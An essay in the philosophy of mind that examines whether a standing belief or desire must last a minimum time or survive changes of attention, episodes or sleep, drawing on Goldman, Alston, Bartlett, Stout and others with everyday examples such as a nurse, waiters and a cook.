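# Whether a Standing Belief or Desire Must Last a Minimum Time or Survive Interruptions

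## Standing and occurrent states, and four ways of requiring them to last

A standing belief or desire is one that a person has while it is not active in thought or action. An occurrent one is active now, as when the person reasons from the belief or acts on the desire. At any given moment, nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing. A dentist filling a tooth still believes that Paris is in France and still wants her son to pass his exams, though she has thought of neither all morning. Philosophers also call standing states dispositional. A disposition is a readiness to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Glass is disposed to break if struck, and the dentist is disposed to answer "France" if asked where Paris is.

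The distinction doesn't specify how long a state must last to count as standing. Some definitions include a condition about time. Other writers treat a state as standing if it persists while the person thinks about something else or sleeps. The dentist's belief about Paris counts as standing either way, since it has lasted for decades and through thousands of nights. The choice matters for short-lived states, such as a cook's belief that the pan is still hot, or whatever a language model comes to treat as true, or to aim at, because of what a user typed a few minutes earlier.

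In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely comes to the front of his mind. When it does, he has the belief occurrently; as soon as he moves to another topic, he has it only dispositionally. The entry adds that the dispositional belief "endures". Its endurance may just be a fact about Harry, who presumably disliked plaid ties last year too, or it may be part of what makes his belief a standing one. The example fits both readings because Harry's belief has every kind of permanence that might be required.

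A case of desire from the philosopher Alvin Goldman is more instructive because the desire fails to prompt action. Goldman wanted cheese but forgot to buy it while he was in the shop. He still wanted it; otherwise, leaving without any would have been a change of mind rather than a lapse of memory. But the desire was not active when it would have made a difference.

A desire can remain standing, without being occurrent, for months. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he gets them, and for most of that time the desire has no effect on what he thinks, feels or does. A desire can also be occurrent without being acted on. Someone who is already up and making breakfast has an occurrent desire to stay in bed if it makes them think longingly of bed. An occurrent desire need not be conscious either. A person who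 wants a new inkstand may break the old one through a clumsiness that the desire causes, without noticing the desire.

### From habits to standing wants

The idea that people have beliefs they are not thinking about is older than the terms "standing" and "occurrent". Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, credits it to the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain. Hume and others had identified belief with the vividness of an idea, which made every belief a conscious episode. In 1859 Bain tied belief to action instead, and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce later made Bain's definition a cornerstone of his pragmatism. Peirce wrote in 1905 that belief is "a habit of mind essentially enduring for some time", and mostly an unconscious one. This early statement of the dispositional view already includes a clause about time. Peirce was contrasting belief with a momentary mode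 of consciousness, and he did not specify how long a belief must last.

Gilbert Ryle made the contrast between dispositions and occurrences central to the philosophy of mind with *The Concept of Mind* (1949). His example is glass, which "may be brittle without ever being shivered". To say that someone knows something, or aspires to something, is to say what they are able or prone to do when the need arises, not to report anything going on in them at the moment. In support, Ryle noted that a man can run for two minutes, stop, and start again after a rest, but nobody says that "he knew so and so for two minutes, then stopped". Alston (1971), in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, counts this among Ryle's arguments that bear only on concepts, that is, on what people mean by words such as "know". Such arguments leave open the nature of the states themselves.

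William Alston had already distinguished "latent" wants from "aroused" ones in 1967. In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Goldman drew much the same distinction between "standing" and "occurrent" wants. He defined a standing want as a disposition to have occurrent wants, one that "lasts with the agent for a reasonable length of time". Gary Bartlett has since disputed that last clause. Taken at face value, it excludes a want that arises, disposes someone to act and disappears within a few seconds, even if it resembles Ben's desire for skates in every other way.

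On Goldman's definition, a standing want is a disposition and occurrent wants are the events that manifest it. Other writers speak of a single belief that is active at some times and not at others. This difference affects what it means for "the same state" to last. In a 1971 paper, Alston attacked an assumption he found in both Ryle and Ryle's critics, that a state picked out by a purely dispositional description cannot also be an occurrence. He pointed out that people might identify an electric current only by what produces it and by the shock it gives, and it might still consist of a stream of moving particles. Similarly, a belief that people identify by what its owner would do may also be some actual condition of the owner, in which case Harry's belief can be one state that is sometimes active. On Goldman's view, "the state outlasted its episode" has to mean that the disposition outlasted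 its manifestation.

### What lasts when a belief lasts

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and their answers suggest different things about how long one has to be there.

For a dispositionalist, to believe something is to have the right dispositions. Someone who believes that it is raining tends to say so when asked, to show surprise if the street turns out to be dry, and to rely on the rain in making plans. Most current versions add private reactions, such as silently drawing a conclusion. The believer's inner structure is secondary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it would seem natural to credit beliefs about filing dates and field goals to an alien of unknown construction who moved to the United States and lived exactly like a tax lawyer who follows football. On this account, a belief lasts exactly as long as the dispositions do. "Corina runs a six-minute mile"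 is true while Corina is asleep, and so are the conditionals that make up her beliefs. Nothing in the bare notion of a disposition requires it to last a minimum time, since a pane of glass that someone melts down a minute after making it was brittle for that minute. A dispositionalist who thinks of belief as a habit, as Peirce did, will find a minimum more natural. A strict dispositionalist may deny that occurrent beliefs exist, because a passing thought about plaid ties manifests a disposition but is not itself a disposition.

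Representationalists hold that a person believes something by having a representation of it, a kind of inner record, stored so that it is available for inference and action. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, and then remembers it while watching a video about molluscs. On this view, the belief is standing during those days because the record is in memory. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe the occurrent phase as activation, in which the content enters working memory, the small store of information a person is using in thought at the moment. They also observe that the distinction between occurrent and standing belief presupposes storage.

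How long a belief lasts then becomes a question about storage, which psychologists can investigate. The storage can be brief. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016) describes a deliberately over-simple architecture in which the mind stores the content "my daughter is at school today" for use whenever it is relevant. That content is out of date by the next morning. A harder question for representationalists is whether holding a content in working memory counts as storing it. If it does not, a content that never leaves working memory is never a standing belief, however long it stays there. On the view that memory consists of separate fragments, Mandelbaum and Ballarini explain, a person may have several copies of one belief. One copy can then vanish while the belief remains.

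Functionalists define belief by its causal role: what typically produces it, what it typically produces, and how it interacts with other states. The definition works roughly like that of a hard drive, which counts as one because of what it does for a computer, whatever it is made of. Functionalists usually list causal relations such as these: looking at a red shirt in good light causes the belief that the shirt is red; believing something leads a person to assert it when conditions favour sincerity; and wanting a result, together with believing that an action will bring it about, leads to an intention to act. None of these relations includes a length of time. A functionalist could add that beliefs typically remain available for later use, but that would describe the kind of state belief is, and a particular belief might be untypical and vanish in a second.

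The three accounts overlap. One can think of a dispositionalist as a functionalist who considers only a belief's effects, not its causes, and many functionalists also accept stored representations.

The same issue arises for desire. On the most widely held theory, a person desires something if they are disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about, so someone who wants a mango still wants it while asleep or drugged. Some philosophers accept only occurrent desires as real and regard so-called standing desires as mere dispositions to generate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire replies that standing desires can explain a person's reactions. In its example, Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's counter because she already wants to know what tea is available to her, and it delights her because she already wants to try new kinds. The entry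 concedes that whatever underlies the disposition could explain these reactions, but says we would ordinarily think of that underlying thing as a desire.

### Four requirements

Someone who says that a standing state must last may mean any of four requirements. A state that meets one usually meets the others, so distinguishing them takes slightly odd examples.

Under the duration requirement, a state must last at least a minimum time, whatever else happens meanwhile. Suppose the minimum is ten minutes, and a chess player spends half an hour on one move, reasoning throughout from the belief that her bishop is pinned. Her belief meets the requirement even if it disappears the instant she moves.

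The same belief fails the episode requirement, which is that a state outlast the episode in which it arose. An episode of engagement is one unbroken stretch during which a particular state is at work, and the chess player's belief was at work from beginning to end. A much briefer belief can meet the requirement. Suppose someone tells a cook that a pan handle is hot. He pulls back his hand, chops an onion for twenty seconds, then remembers the handle and reaches for a cloth. A minute later the pan is in the sink and he has forgotten about the handle. His belief was at work, then not at work, then at work again, all in under two minutes. Because one conversation can contain many such episodes, a state may outlast its episode and still end with the conversation.

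Under the attention requirement, a state must survive the person's attention turning to something else. This is easy to confuse with outlasting an episode, since the two normally happen together, as they did for the cook. But a state that is at work without attention can meet the attention requirement without outlasting its episode. A driver who believes that his exit is on the left may move into the left lane while absorbed in an argument with his passenger. His belief has survived the change of attention, but it has been at work the whole time, and if he loses it on taking the exit, it never outlasted its episode. The reverse is also possible. A diner adding up a bill uses the price of the wine, sets it aside while she adds the desserts, and returns to it to check the total. Then her phone rings and she forgets the price. Her attention had been on the bill until then, so her belief about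 the price outlasted its episode but did not survive the call. A related idea is Wittgenstein's "genuine duration", his term for the way sensations and moods fill a stretch of time and can break off with sleep or distraction.

The sleep requirement is that a state must survive sleep or another loss of consciousness. A father's belief that his daughter is at school today can last through a day of meetings and be gone the next morning, so a state can survive distraction without surviving sleep. The reverse is also possible. A train passenger thinking that the next stop is hers nods off for a minute, wakes with the thought still there, and loses it when her neighbour starts talking. Her belief survived a loss of consciousness but lasted less than the ten-minute minimum.

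### Actual and possible survival

Each requirement has two versions, one requiring that the state actually lasted and the other requiring only that it would have lasted if the occasion had come.

| Requirement | Actual survival | Possible survival |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | The state lasted the minimum time. | The state would have lasted the minimum time if nothing had cut it short. |
| Episode | The episode ended and the person still had the state. | The person would still have had the state if the episode had ended. |
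| Attention | The person's attention turned elsewhere and the state remained. | The state would have remained if the person's attention had turned elsewhere. |
| Sleep | The person lost consciousness and had the state afterwards. | The person would have had the state afterwards if they had lost consciousness. |

Two travellers hear at noon that their train leaves from platform six, and both take it in equally well. One reads a newspaper for an hour and then walks to platform six. The other dies of a heart attack a second after noon. If a standing belief must actually survive a change of attention, only the first traveller had one. If it only has to be able to survive, both did, provided that the second traveller's belief would have lasted had he lived. The first requirement makes whether a traveller has a standing belief at noon depend on what happens afterwards, while the second makes it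 depend on his condition at noon. The second is closer to how people judge brittleness, since they call a glass brittle even if nobody ever strikes it.

Claims about possible survival are vague until someone specifies the interruption. A state might survive a colleague's quiet question but not a fire alarm, though both change a person's attention, and it might survive a short nap but not a general anaesthetic. Alston's treatment of dispositions suggests how to make such claims more definite. He supposes that a person gets depressed under criticism because of a modification in some part of the brain, and keeps this tendency only as long as the modification remains. The modification is the basis of the disposition. Whether a belief would have survived a given interruption then depends on whether its basis would have stayed in place.

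A state's actual survival is good evidence that it can survive, but actual survival can be hard to establish. A person may have the same belief before and after an interruption because it lasted or because they formed it again.

### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Robert Audi drew the relevant distinction in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994). A person with a dispositional belief already has the belief and can call it up from memory. A person with a disposition to believe does not yet have the belief but would form it if the occasion arose. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but would deny it at once if asked. Many writers say that such people tacitly believed all along that he was not, because this follows so easily from other things they believe. They say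 the same about the beliefs that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Audi's distinction allows one to say instead that people were only disposed to believe these things. His later paper *Doxasticism* (2019) extends the idea to perception and other experiences, and argues that these produce far fewer beliefs than philosophers have commonly supposed.

Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, makes the difference precise with two of Audi's terms. The realization conditions of a disposition are the circumstances that trigger it, and its constitutive manifestations are the responses that make it the disposition it is. For a fragile glass, these are pressure and shattering. Byerly is disposed to believe that he is seeing a black cat when he has the visual experience of one. The experience is the realization condition, and the new belief is the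 manifestation. Someone who already believes that there is a black cat in the garden is disposed to use that belief rather than to acquire one, for example by mentioning the cat when asked or keeping the dog indoors.

How long a state lasts does not distinguish these cases. Byerly has presumably been ready to recognise black cats since childhood, while the cook's belief about the handle lasted two minutes. Goldman's wording has the same problem. A man who always wants bread when he smells it baking has had a disposition to have occurrent wants for bread for years, but when he is nowhere near a bakery, it may be wrong to say that he wants bread.

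A standing belief is especially easy to confuse with a mere readiness to form one when the state is short-lived. Suppose that for ten minutes a man in a waiting room could have told anyone who asked that there were four empty chairs. He may have believed this for the whole ten minutes and lost the belief on leaving, or he may have had no belief about the number but been ready to form one while the chairs were in view. His answers would be the same either way, since looking takes no longer than remembering. One can try to tell the difference by asking him where he can't see the chairs, such as in the corridor. If he can still answer, he has retained something, but he might be counting the chairs in a remembered scene and forming the belief only then.

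The mistake can also make a series of brief states look like a single lasting one. A woman waiting for a noon train glances at the station clock every few minutes and each time believes that it is not yet noon. She may have one belief that lasts all morning, or she may form a new belief at each glance and lose it before the next. In the second case, only her readiness to believe what the clock shows lasts all morning.

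## Whether a standing state must last a minimum time

Goldman's "reasonable length of time" is a duration requirement with no figure attached. An argument for some minimum can start from three premises:

1. Ordinary words for dispositions, such as "irritable", apply to lasting traits.
2. Part of what makes a state a belief is that the mind stores it and uses it later.
3. A state that disappears at once explains very little of what a person does.

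If all of these are true, a state that lasts a second or two lacks most of what makes the idea of a standing belief useful, so a definition could reasonably exclude it.

### Words, storage and explanation

Philosophers have long linked dispositions of the mind with permanence. In *The Categories*, Aristotle distinguished "habit" from "disposition" because habits are more lasting and more firmly established. He counted knowledge as a habit because only a great upheaval, such as an illness, is likely to dislodge it. He considered irascibility a quality of the soul when it is part of the temper a person is born with. His habits are closer than his dispositions to what philosophers now call standing beliefs.

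But "irritable" also describes moods. Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, points out that irritability can be quite short-lived, and that the person is disposed to get angry at trivial things for as long as the mood lasts. A man who slept badly may be irritable until he has had coffee. Alston likewise thought that being irritable is a plausible example of a condition someone is actually in now. The suggestion of permanence seems to come from phrases like "an irritable man", which describe character.

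Irritability is also a poor model for belief. Stout calls it a second-order disposition because it is a readiness to become angry, and anger is a readiness to shout, sulk or slam doors. A belief would correspond to anger, and irritability to something like gullibility. People naturally say that someone was angry for a minute. They also say "for a minute I believed him", though the belief may have been in mind for the whole minute.

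The premise about storage has more support. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend psychofunctionalism, the view that it is up to cognitive science, not common sense, to discover the causal roles that define mental states. They hold that minds literally store beliefs, in the sense that other computational systems store representations. The regularities they list include that a belief grows stronger over time if left alone and becomes easier to access the more often it is activated. A belief that vanished within a second would have no time to do either, so one might doubt that it played the role of a belief at all.

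However, regularities of this kind hold only under certain conditions. A belief that someone corrects after one second has not been left alone, so its failure to grow stronger is not an exception to the rule. The comparison with computers also counts against a minimum. A program can write a number into memory and overwrite it a microsecond later, and the memory still held the number for that microsecond. The psychofunctional account does support requiring that a belief be the kind of state the mind can store and use again. A very short-lived state can meet this requirement, because it concerns what could happen to the state.

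The account also suggests a test for storage that does not require waiting. Other things being equal, people should retrieve a stored belief faster than they infer a new one. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127, which they have to work out. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum warn that the comparison is only relative, since recalling a password after a long gap may take longer than an easy inference. In principle, a psychologist could apply the test to something a person learned five seconds ago.

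Brief states can explain brief events, although a state that lasts two seconds could not explain years of evening classes, as a wish to become a doctor may. Alston describes a man concentrating on building a bookcase. At one stage he is disposed to steady a particular board with his left hand if it begins to slip, and at another to adjust the hammer if he hits a nail badly. Each disposition may last only a few seconds, but if the board does slip, the first explains why it stayed up.

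A long-lasting disposition cannot explain a particular event on its own. Ryle observed in *The Concept of Mind* that a man's politeness does not by itself account for his passing the salt at a given moment, just as the brittleness of a glass does not account for its breaking at 10 p.m. Something has to trigger the disposition, such as a neighbour's request or a stone hitting the glass. To explain why the man passed the salt, it matters that he was polite when his neighbour asked, but not whether he had been polite since childhood. Politeness since childhood would, however, help to explain the rest of his life.

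Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss a 1959 experiment that illustrates the same point with a belief. Festinger and Carlsmith had people turn knobs for no purpose and then asked them to tell others in the waiting room that it had been fun. Some were paid $20 for this and others $1, and those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. On the explanation that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept, everyone disliked the task at first, but only those paid $20 had a good reason to lie about it. For those paid $1, lying conflicted with their view of themselves as decent, and they escaped the discomfort by coming to believe that the task really was fun. Their earlier belief that it was dull may have lasted less than an afternoon, but without it they would not have been lying and would not have felt that discomfort.

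### A belief that ends at once

In a note in *Occurrent states*, Bartlett (2017) rejects the requirement that a standing state last a minimum time. Standing states typically last longer than occurrent ones, but he regards this as a contingent fact. A standing belief may end as soon as its owner encounters a defeater, which is information that contradicts the belief or discredits its source. Terror of a snake may also stay occurrent for hours.

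The snake example is a good objection to sorting states by length alone. A hiker stuck on a ledge beside a snake may be terrified all afternoon, but the terror is active throughout, keeping her still and her eyes on the animal. Lasting that long does not make it a standing state. Someone who requires a minimum time can accept this, because they can hold that lasting long enough is necessary for being a standing state without holding that it is sufficient. The objection to a minimum time therefore has to rest on the defeater example.

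A belief held for twenty years before a defeater ends it meets any minimum anyone is likely to propose. A minimum matters when the defeater arrives just after the belief forms. Suppose a nurse is reading on a whiteboard that the ward meeting is at three when a colleague says "no, four." She may have had only a passing judgment that ended before she turned to anything else. It would be hard to call that a standing belief.

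Now suppose that she reads the line and turns away to check a drip, and her colleague speaks three seconds later. During those three seconds she is not thinking about the meeting. If someone asked when it was, she would say "three" without looking back at the board, and if someone suggested coffee at three, she would decline. Her state is of the same kind as the dentist's belief about Paris, but lasts for much less time. In this version of the case, she does seem to have a standing belief.

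One could object that she had only a memory of the words on the board, and would have formed a belief about the meeting if someone had asked. Audi's distinction allows for that, but it does not support a minimum time, because waiting does not turn a memory of words into a belief about a meeting. If she had only the memory after three seconds, she might still have had only the memory after three hours, had nobody corrected her.

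The "sleeper effect", which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, is a better reason to doubt that defeaters end beliefs at once. Someone reads a claim in a newspaper they distrust and rejects it immediately, but over time they stop connecting the claim with its source and come to believe it more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that people may acquire beliefs automatically, even ones they do not consciously endorse. If so, a correction may often leave the old belief in storage, and the nurse may still vaguely expect something at three. Corrections would then end beliefs completely less often than Bartlett's example suggests. That is not much of a problem for him, since he needs only a possible case, and forgetting can end a belief as quickly as a correction can.

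A defender of the requirement might weaken it, so that a state only has to be one that would have lasted long enough if nothing had interfered. The nurse's belief meets this weaker requirement, because it would have lasted until the meeting had the colleague kept quiet, so Bartlett's case is no longer a counterexample. But almost any disposition meets it too. Stout suggests that dispositions are arguably robust, in that they persist unless something interferes. If correction, distraction and forgetting all count as interference, any disposition would have lasted ten minutes, or ten years, without it. If ordinary forgetting does not count, the defender has to specify how long a belief must withstand it, and so still has to set a minimum time.

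### Just under and just over ten seconds

A rule might require a standing belief to last at least ten seconds. Suppose two waiters in different restaurants hear that someone at table four has a nut allergy. Both go off to clear plates and stop thinking about it, though either would mention the allergy at once if the cook asked about table four. After nine seconds, a crashing tray makes the first waiter forget the allergy for good. The same thing happens to the second waiter after eleven seconds. Under the ten-second rule, only the second waiter had a standing belief.

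The rule might concern how long a belief lasts in total or how long it has lasted so far. On the first reading, whether a waiter has a standing belief after five seconds depends on what happens later, as with the two travellers bound for platform six. On the second, neither waiter has a standing belief after five seconds, and the second waiter acquires one after ten. The answer then doesn't depend on the future, but this reading has a strange consequence for beliefs that last. A girl learns her new address, which she will remember all her life, and immediately turns to a toy. For the next ten seconds she has neither an occurrent belief about her address, since it isn't at work, nor a standing one, since it is too recent.

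Some mental phenomena require a stretch of time. Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, discusses the experience of watching an object vanish. The viewer never sees the scene with and without the object at the same instant, so seeing it vanish must include some time before and after the object disappears. This is a problem for the common assumption that a person is in a state throughout a period because she is in it at each instant of that period. The waiters' belief doesn't raise this problem, because nothing about the allergy has to happen over time for a waiter to believe in it, and his condition after five seconds seems to determine whether he believes in it then.

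Alston proposed that two descriptions pick out different states of a thing only if those states would contribute differently to what the thing causes and undergoes. He meant this rule for the states of a single thing, but we can ask the same question about two people. Up to the ninth second, the waiters' beliefs would have contributed in the same way to anything the two men did, so a difference in kind between the beliefs would have had no effect during that time. The same argument applies to a minimum of one second or one hour, with a different pair of waiters.

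The natural reply is that the line between short-lived and standing states need not be sharp. Ryle said that habits and motives shade into one another gradually, as day does into night in England, and short-lived and standing states might do the same. A standing state could still have a minimum duration if that minimum were vague, just as "tall" is a useful word although no particular millimetre makes a person tall.

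This deals with the complaint that ten seconds is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that length of time is the right thing to measure, as height is for "tall". To test that, we should compare cases far from the border. A third waiter remembers the allergy for nine years because the customer becomes a regular, and his belief is a standing one on anyone's view. But it is hard to say what he has in the first nine seconds that the forgetful waiter lacks. Anyone who still feels that a nine-second belief cannot be standing may be imagining that it is in use the whole time, like a telephone number that a person repeats under their breath until they dial it.

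Another reply is that standing comes in degrees, and that the nine-year belief is more standing than the nine-second one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for degrees of a related sort, in how many mental systems can use a stored representation, how easily they can use it, under how wide a range of conditions, and with how much effect on behaviour. But these are degrees of access, which a state has at a given moment and which need not increase with how long it lasts. A man may retain a primary-school classmate's name for forty years but recall it only when he sees the class photograph, whereas the forgetful waiter could have recalled the allergy instantly. If the degrees are instead degrees of duration, then a state that lasts one second is standing to a very small degree. That abandons the minimum-time requirement, under which such a state would not be standing at all.

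Perhaps the most principled minimum would be the time a person needs to use the state. If a belief disappeared before its owner could act on it or draw a conclusion from it, it could never do anything that beliefs do. Even this minimum is open to question. Stout describes a device, borrowed from the philosopher C. B. Martin, that makes a wire non-conductive whenever someone applies a voltage to it. The wire never carries a current, yet it is conductive until the device acts. Similarly, a belief might be real even if it always vanished before its owner could use it. The analogy is imperfect because the device acts only when someone tests the wire, so one could reasonably still defend the minimum. But this minimum would be a fraction of a second and would exclude hardly any belief a person is likely to have.

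### Stability and engagement

If duration does not distinguish standing states from occurrent ones, another criterion is needed. Bartlett rejects two familiar proposals, that occurrent states are the conscious ones and that standing states are the dispositional ones. He holds instead that occurrent states are active. A thing is active, in his sense, when certain of its salient properties are changing over time. An occurrent state consists in the fluctuation of such properties, and a standing state consists in their stability. He takes these to be properties of the brain.

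Requiring stability does bring back a short minimum time, since nothing can be stable without being stable over some period. Suppose that a property of some group of neurons rises and falls in a smooth wave 40 times a second. Within a tenth of a millisecond, it can change by at most 2π × 40 × 0.0001, or about 2.5 per cent, of the wave's height above its midpoint, so it is almost indistinguishable from a stable property. Over a full cycle of 25 milliseconds, the difference is plain. A claim that something is stable therefore needs a stretch of time at least comparable to the period of the fluctuations it rules out. For a brain, that might be a small part of a second. This minimum comes from the speed at which neurons change, and the nurse's three-second belief lasts well beyond it.

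Whether a state counts as static also depends on the timescale. Alston argued that whatever underlies a disposition has to be static, but he allowed an exception. A brain cycle that takes a ten-thousandth of a second might underlie a response that takes a tenth of a second. The cycle is a process, but the person is equally ready to respond at every point in it, so it is effectively static relative to the response. Over a longer period, a belief that gains strength through the sleeper effect changes while the person isn't thinking about it. Bartlett can say that neither change is of the salient kind, but he then has to explain which changes are salient, and it is hard to see how he could do so without mentioning what the state does for the person.

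Stout instead objects that Bartlett moves from saying that a person is in an active state when undergoing some process to saying that the state is that process. A father who jumps up and down on his hat because his son has crashed the car is showing his anger, but the jumping isn't the anger. He was angry in the same way an hour earlier, while calmly feeding the cat. On Stout's view, there is one state throughout, dormant at first and then active.

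A second proposal distinguishes occurrent from standing states by functional engagement. A state is occurrent when it is causally interacting with other mental states, or with the lower-level processes that bring information in and send commands out, and standing otherwise. The nurse's belief is occurrent while she reads the board, standing while she checks the drip, and occurrent again when her colleague corrects her. The hiker's terror is occurrent all afternoon. Neither classification depends on how long the state lasted.

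Functionalists have a particular reason to prefer this proposal. In *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2017), Bartlett argues that experiences are processes and that a functional state, as usually conceived, cannot be a process. He concludes that functionalists must stop defining such states by purely abstract causal roles. If a state is occurrent when it is engaged, they can say instead that it has its role all the time and is occurrent while carrying it out.

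The two proposals also handle unchanging experiences differently. Alston's example is a feeling of tightness in the throat that stays exactly the same until it stops. The feeling is plainly occurrent, but nothing about it seems to fluctuate. Bartlett could borrow Brian O'Shaughnessy's point, quoted by Steward, that each moment of an experience is a new happening even when its type and content don't change, unlike someone's continuing knowledge that 9 and 5 make 14. The engagement proposal needs no such answer, because a tight throat that makes someone swallow or lose track of a conversation is interacting with other things.

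Engagement also has difficulty with very short gaps. A boy adding two numbers on paper carries a one, adds the next pair of digits, and then adds the one. For perhaps half a second, his belief that there is a one to carry doesn't interact with anything. Strictly, it is a standing belief for that half-second. Many people would rather say that it was in use for the whole sum, which gives the wish for a minimum time some appeal. But one can satisfy that wish by deciding how finely to divide an episode of engagement. If the whole addition is one episode, the belief was occurrent throughout, and the half-second gap gives no reason to deny that the nurse's belief was a standing one while she did something unrelated and didn't use it.

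On either proposal, a disposition need not have a standing phase. Stout gives the example of closing a switch in a circuit with a battery and a bulb. The circuit gains the disposition to carry a current and manifests it at the same moment, then loses it when someone opens the switch, so the disposition lasts exactly as long as the current. The two are still distinct, because if the battery had run down, the closed circuit would have been ready to carry a current without carrying one. A belief could likewise be a disposition even if it is in use for as long as it exists.

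### Lasting and resisting evidence

Aristotle describes habit as "more lasting" and "more firmly established". How long a belief lasts is different from how well it resists contrary evidence, but the two are easy to confuse because knowledge that is hard to dislodge usually lasts. Some of the appeal of requiring a minimum time may come from this confusion.

David Hume's remarks on belief are similarly ambiguous. He described belief as firm and steady as well as vivid, and the Hume scholar Louis Loeb reads him as treating it as a steady disposition with a settled influence on thought and action. "Steady" could mean long-lasting, but in Loeb's reading, beliefs become unsettled mainly when they conflict with the person's other beliefs, especially when the person reflects on them.

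The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb formalizes resistance in his stability theory of belief. Roughly, a person believes something if they give it a high probability and would still do so after learning anything their beliefs leave open. If "high" means more than one half, the condition for believing X is that P(X | E), the probability of X given evidence E, exceeds 1/2 for every E that the person's beliefs leave open and that has a probability above zero.

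A claim can be highly probable and still fail the test. In a raffle with 100 tickets and one winner, the probability that ticket 17 will lose is 0.99. But if the organiser announces that the winner is either 17 or 18, it falls to 0.5, so "ticket 17 will lose" fails. Now suppose a woman has mislaid her umbrella, and the only places it could be are the office, the café and the train, to which she gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Evidence that leaves the office open can only rule out one or both of the others. Ruling out the train raises the office to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and ruling out the café raises it to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. "It is at the office" therefore passes, although it is much less probable than the claim about the ticket. The test concerns only her probabilities at one moment, so she could pass it at noon and have forgotten about the umbrella a few seconds later.

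A belief can resist contrary evidence and still be brief. Suppose a shop assistant counts the notes in the till three times and gets 47 each time. If a colleague guessed 45, she would still believe there were 47. But she writes the number down, turns to a customer, and forgets it within twenty seconds. She loses the belief without being persuaded otherwise, because resisting evidence and remembering are different abilities.

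A belief can also be long-lasting and fragile. Suppose a man misreads a letterbox on the day he moves in, and for thirty years he believes his neighbour is called Pike and addresses Christmas cards to him under that name. He has no stake in the matter and would drop the belief as soon as anyone corrected him, but nobody does. If a standing belief had to be resistant to evidence, he would have had no standing belief about the name in all that time.

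A belief can also resist change for reasons other than good evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone who has joined a cult, praised it to friends and family, and then receives undeniable proof of its failings. They predict that the person will come to believe in the cult more strongly. This resistance comes from what the person would lose by giving up the belief, so a recent convert who has already told everyone may resist as strongly as a member of twenty years.

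## Short-lived human beliefs and desires

Mole (2018), in *Wittgenstein on the duration and timing of mental phenomena*, describes an ordinary case of knowledge with a beginning and an end. Smith looks up Jones's telephone number and knows it until she hears the lottery results, which push it out of her mind. Wittgenstein had remarked that nobody could time knowledge with a stopwatch, although people can time an impression that way. Mole doesn't think the vagueness of the word "know" fully explains this, because words for impressions are vague too. Another possible reason is that knowledge may depend on later events, so that people can time it only in retrospect. Similarly, nobody can start a stopwatch at the winning goal of a football match, because nobody knows that it is the winner until the match ends. Neither difficulty means that Smith's knowledge had no duration.

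Mole does not describe what Smith did between looking up the number and hearing the results, and whether she meets the episode requirement depends on that. If she muttered the digits all the way to the telephone, she was using her knowledge the whole time. If she fed the cat first and then dialled correctly, she knew the number for a while without using it, then used it to dial. In either case, she may have known it for less than a minute.

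We can ask of other brief states, too, whether a person has them while not using them and whether they would guide action if needed. A man puts his coffee on a bookshelf to sign for a parcel. While he signs, nothing he thinks or does depends on where the coffee is. Then he reaches behind him without looking and picks it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk among the mundane things people believe, and this man's belief seems to be of the same kind, although he will move the cup again in a minute. It matters that he reached without looking, because if he had turned round and searched the shelf, he might have been forming the belief anew.

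A driver checks her mirror, sees that the left lane is clear, and decides to stay where she is. She then looks at the lorry in front and starts reading the slogan on its doors. Two seconds later the lorry brakes, and she swerves left without checking again. Her belief that the left lane was clear guided the swerve, but it may never have been idle. A driver may keep track of the space around her the whole time, in which case the belief was occurrent throughout. If she did stop thinking about the lane when she decided to stay where she was, it was a standing belief for about two seconds.

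A whim usually influences what a person thinks or does for as long as it lasts. A woman passing a kiosk wants an ice cream, pictures the flavours, looks at the queue, and a minute later no longer cares. Suppose instead that a friend asks her for directions to the station while she is looking at the queue. She works out the route, explains it, and then steps towards the kiosk. She may have wanted the ice cream throughout, or the sight of the kiosk may have made her want it again. The first explanation would be more likely if the friend had led her round the corner, where she couldn't see the kiosk, and offered to buy her something, and she had asked for an ice cream.

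A ten-minute minimum would exclude all of these states, whether or not they were ever idle, and that seems wrong. They are short because cups move, lanes fill up and people dial numbers once. A belief that the left lane is clear would be dangerous if it lasted ten minutes. Requiring constant availability has the same fault. Philosophers have discussed this requirement as a test of whether information in a notebook can be part of someone's mind, and a commenter on the blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* objects that the contents of short-term memory fail it by definition.

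### Dispositions that last for a second

Suppose an electrician switches a circuit on and straight off again, so that a bare wire is live for one second. Nobody touches it, but anyone who had touched it during that second would have got a shock. A safety inspector would still count the wire as having been live, even for so short a time.

People also attribute mental dispositions to someone for short periods. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) describes Carlos as disposed today to get angry if his car doesn't start. His version of dispositionalism requires a believer to have enough of the relevant dispositions, but not to have them for any minimum time.

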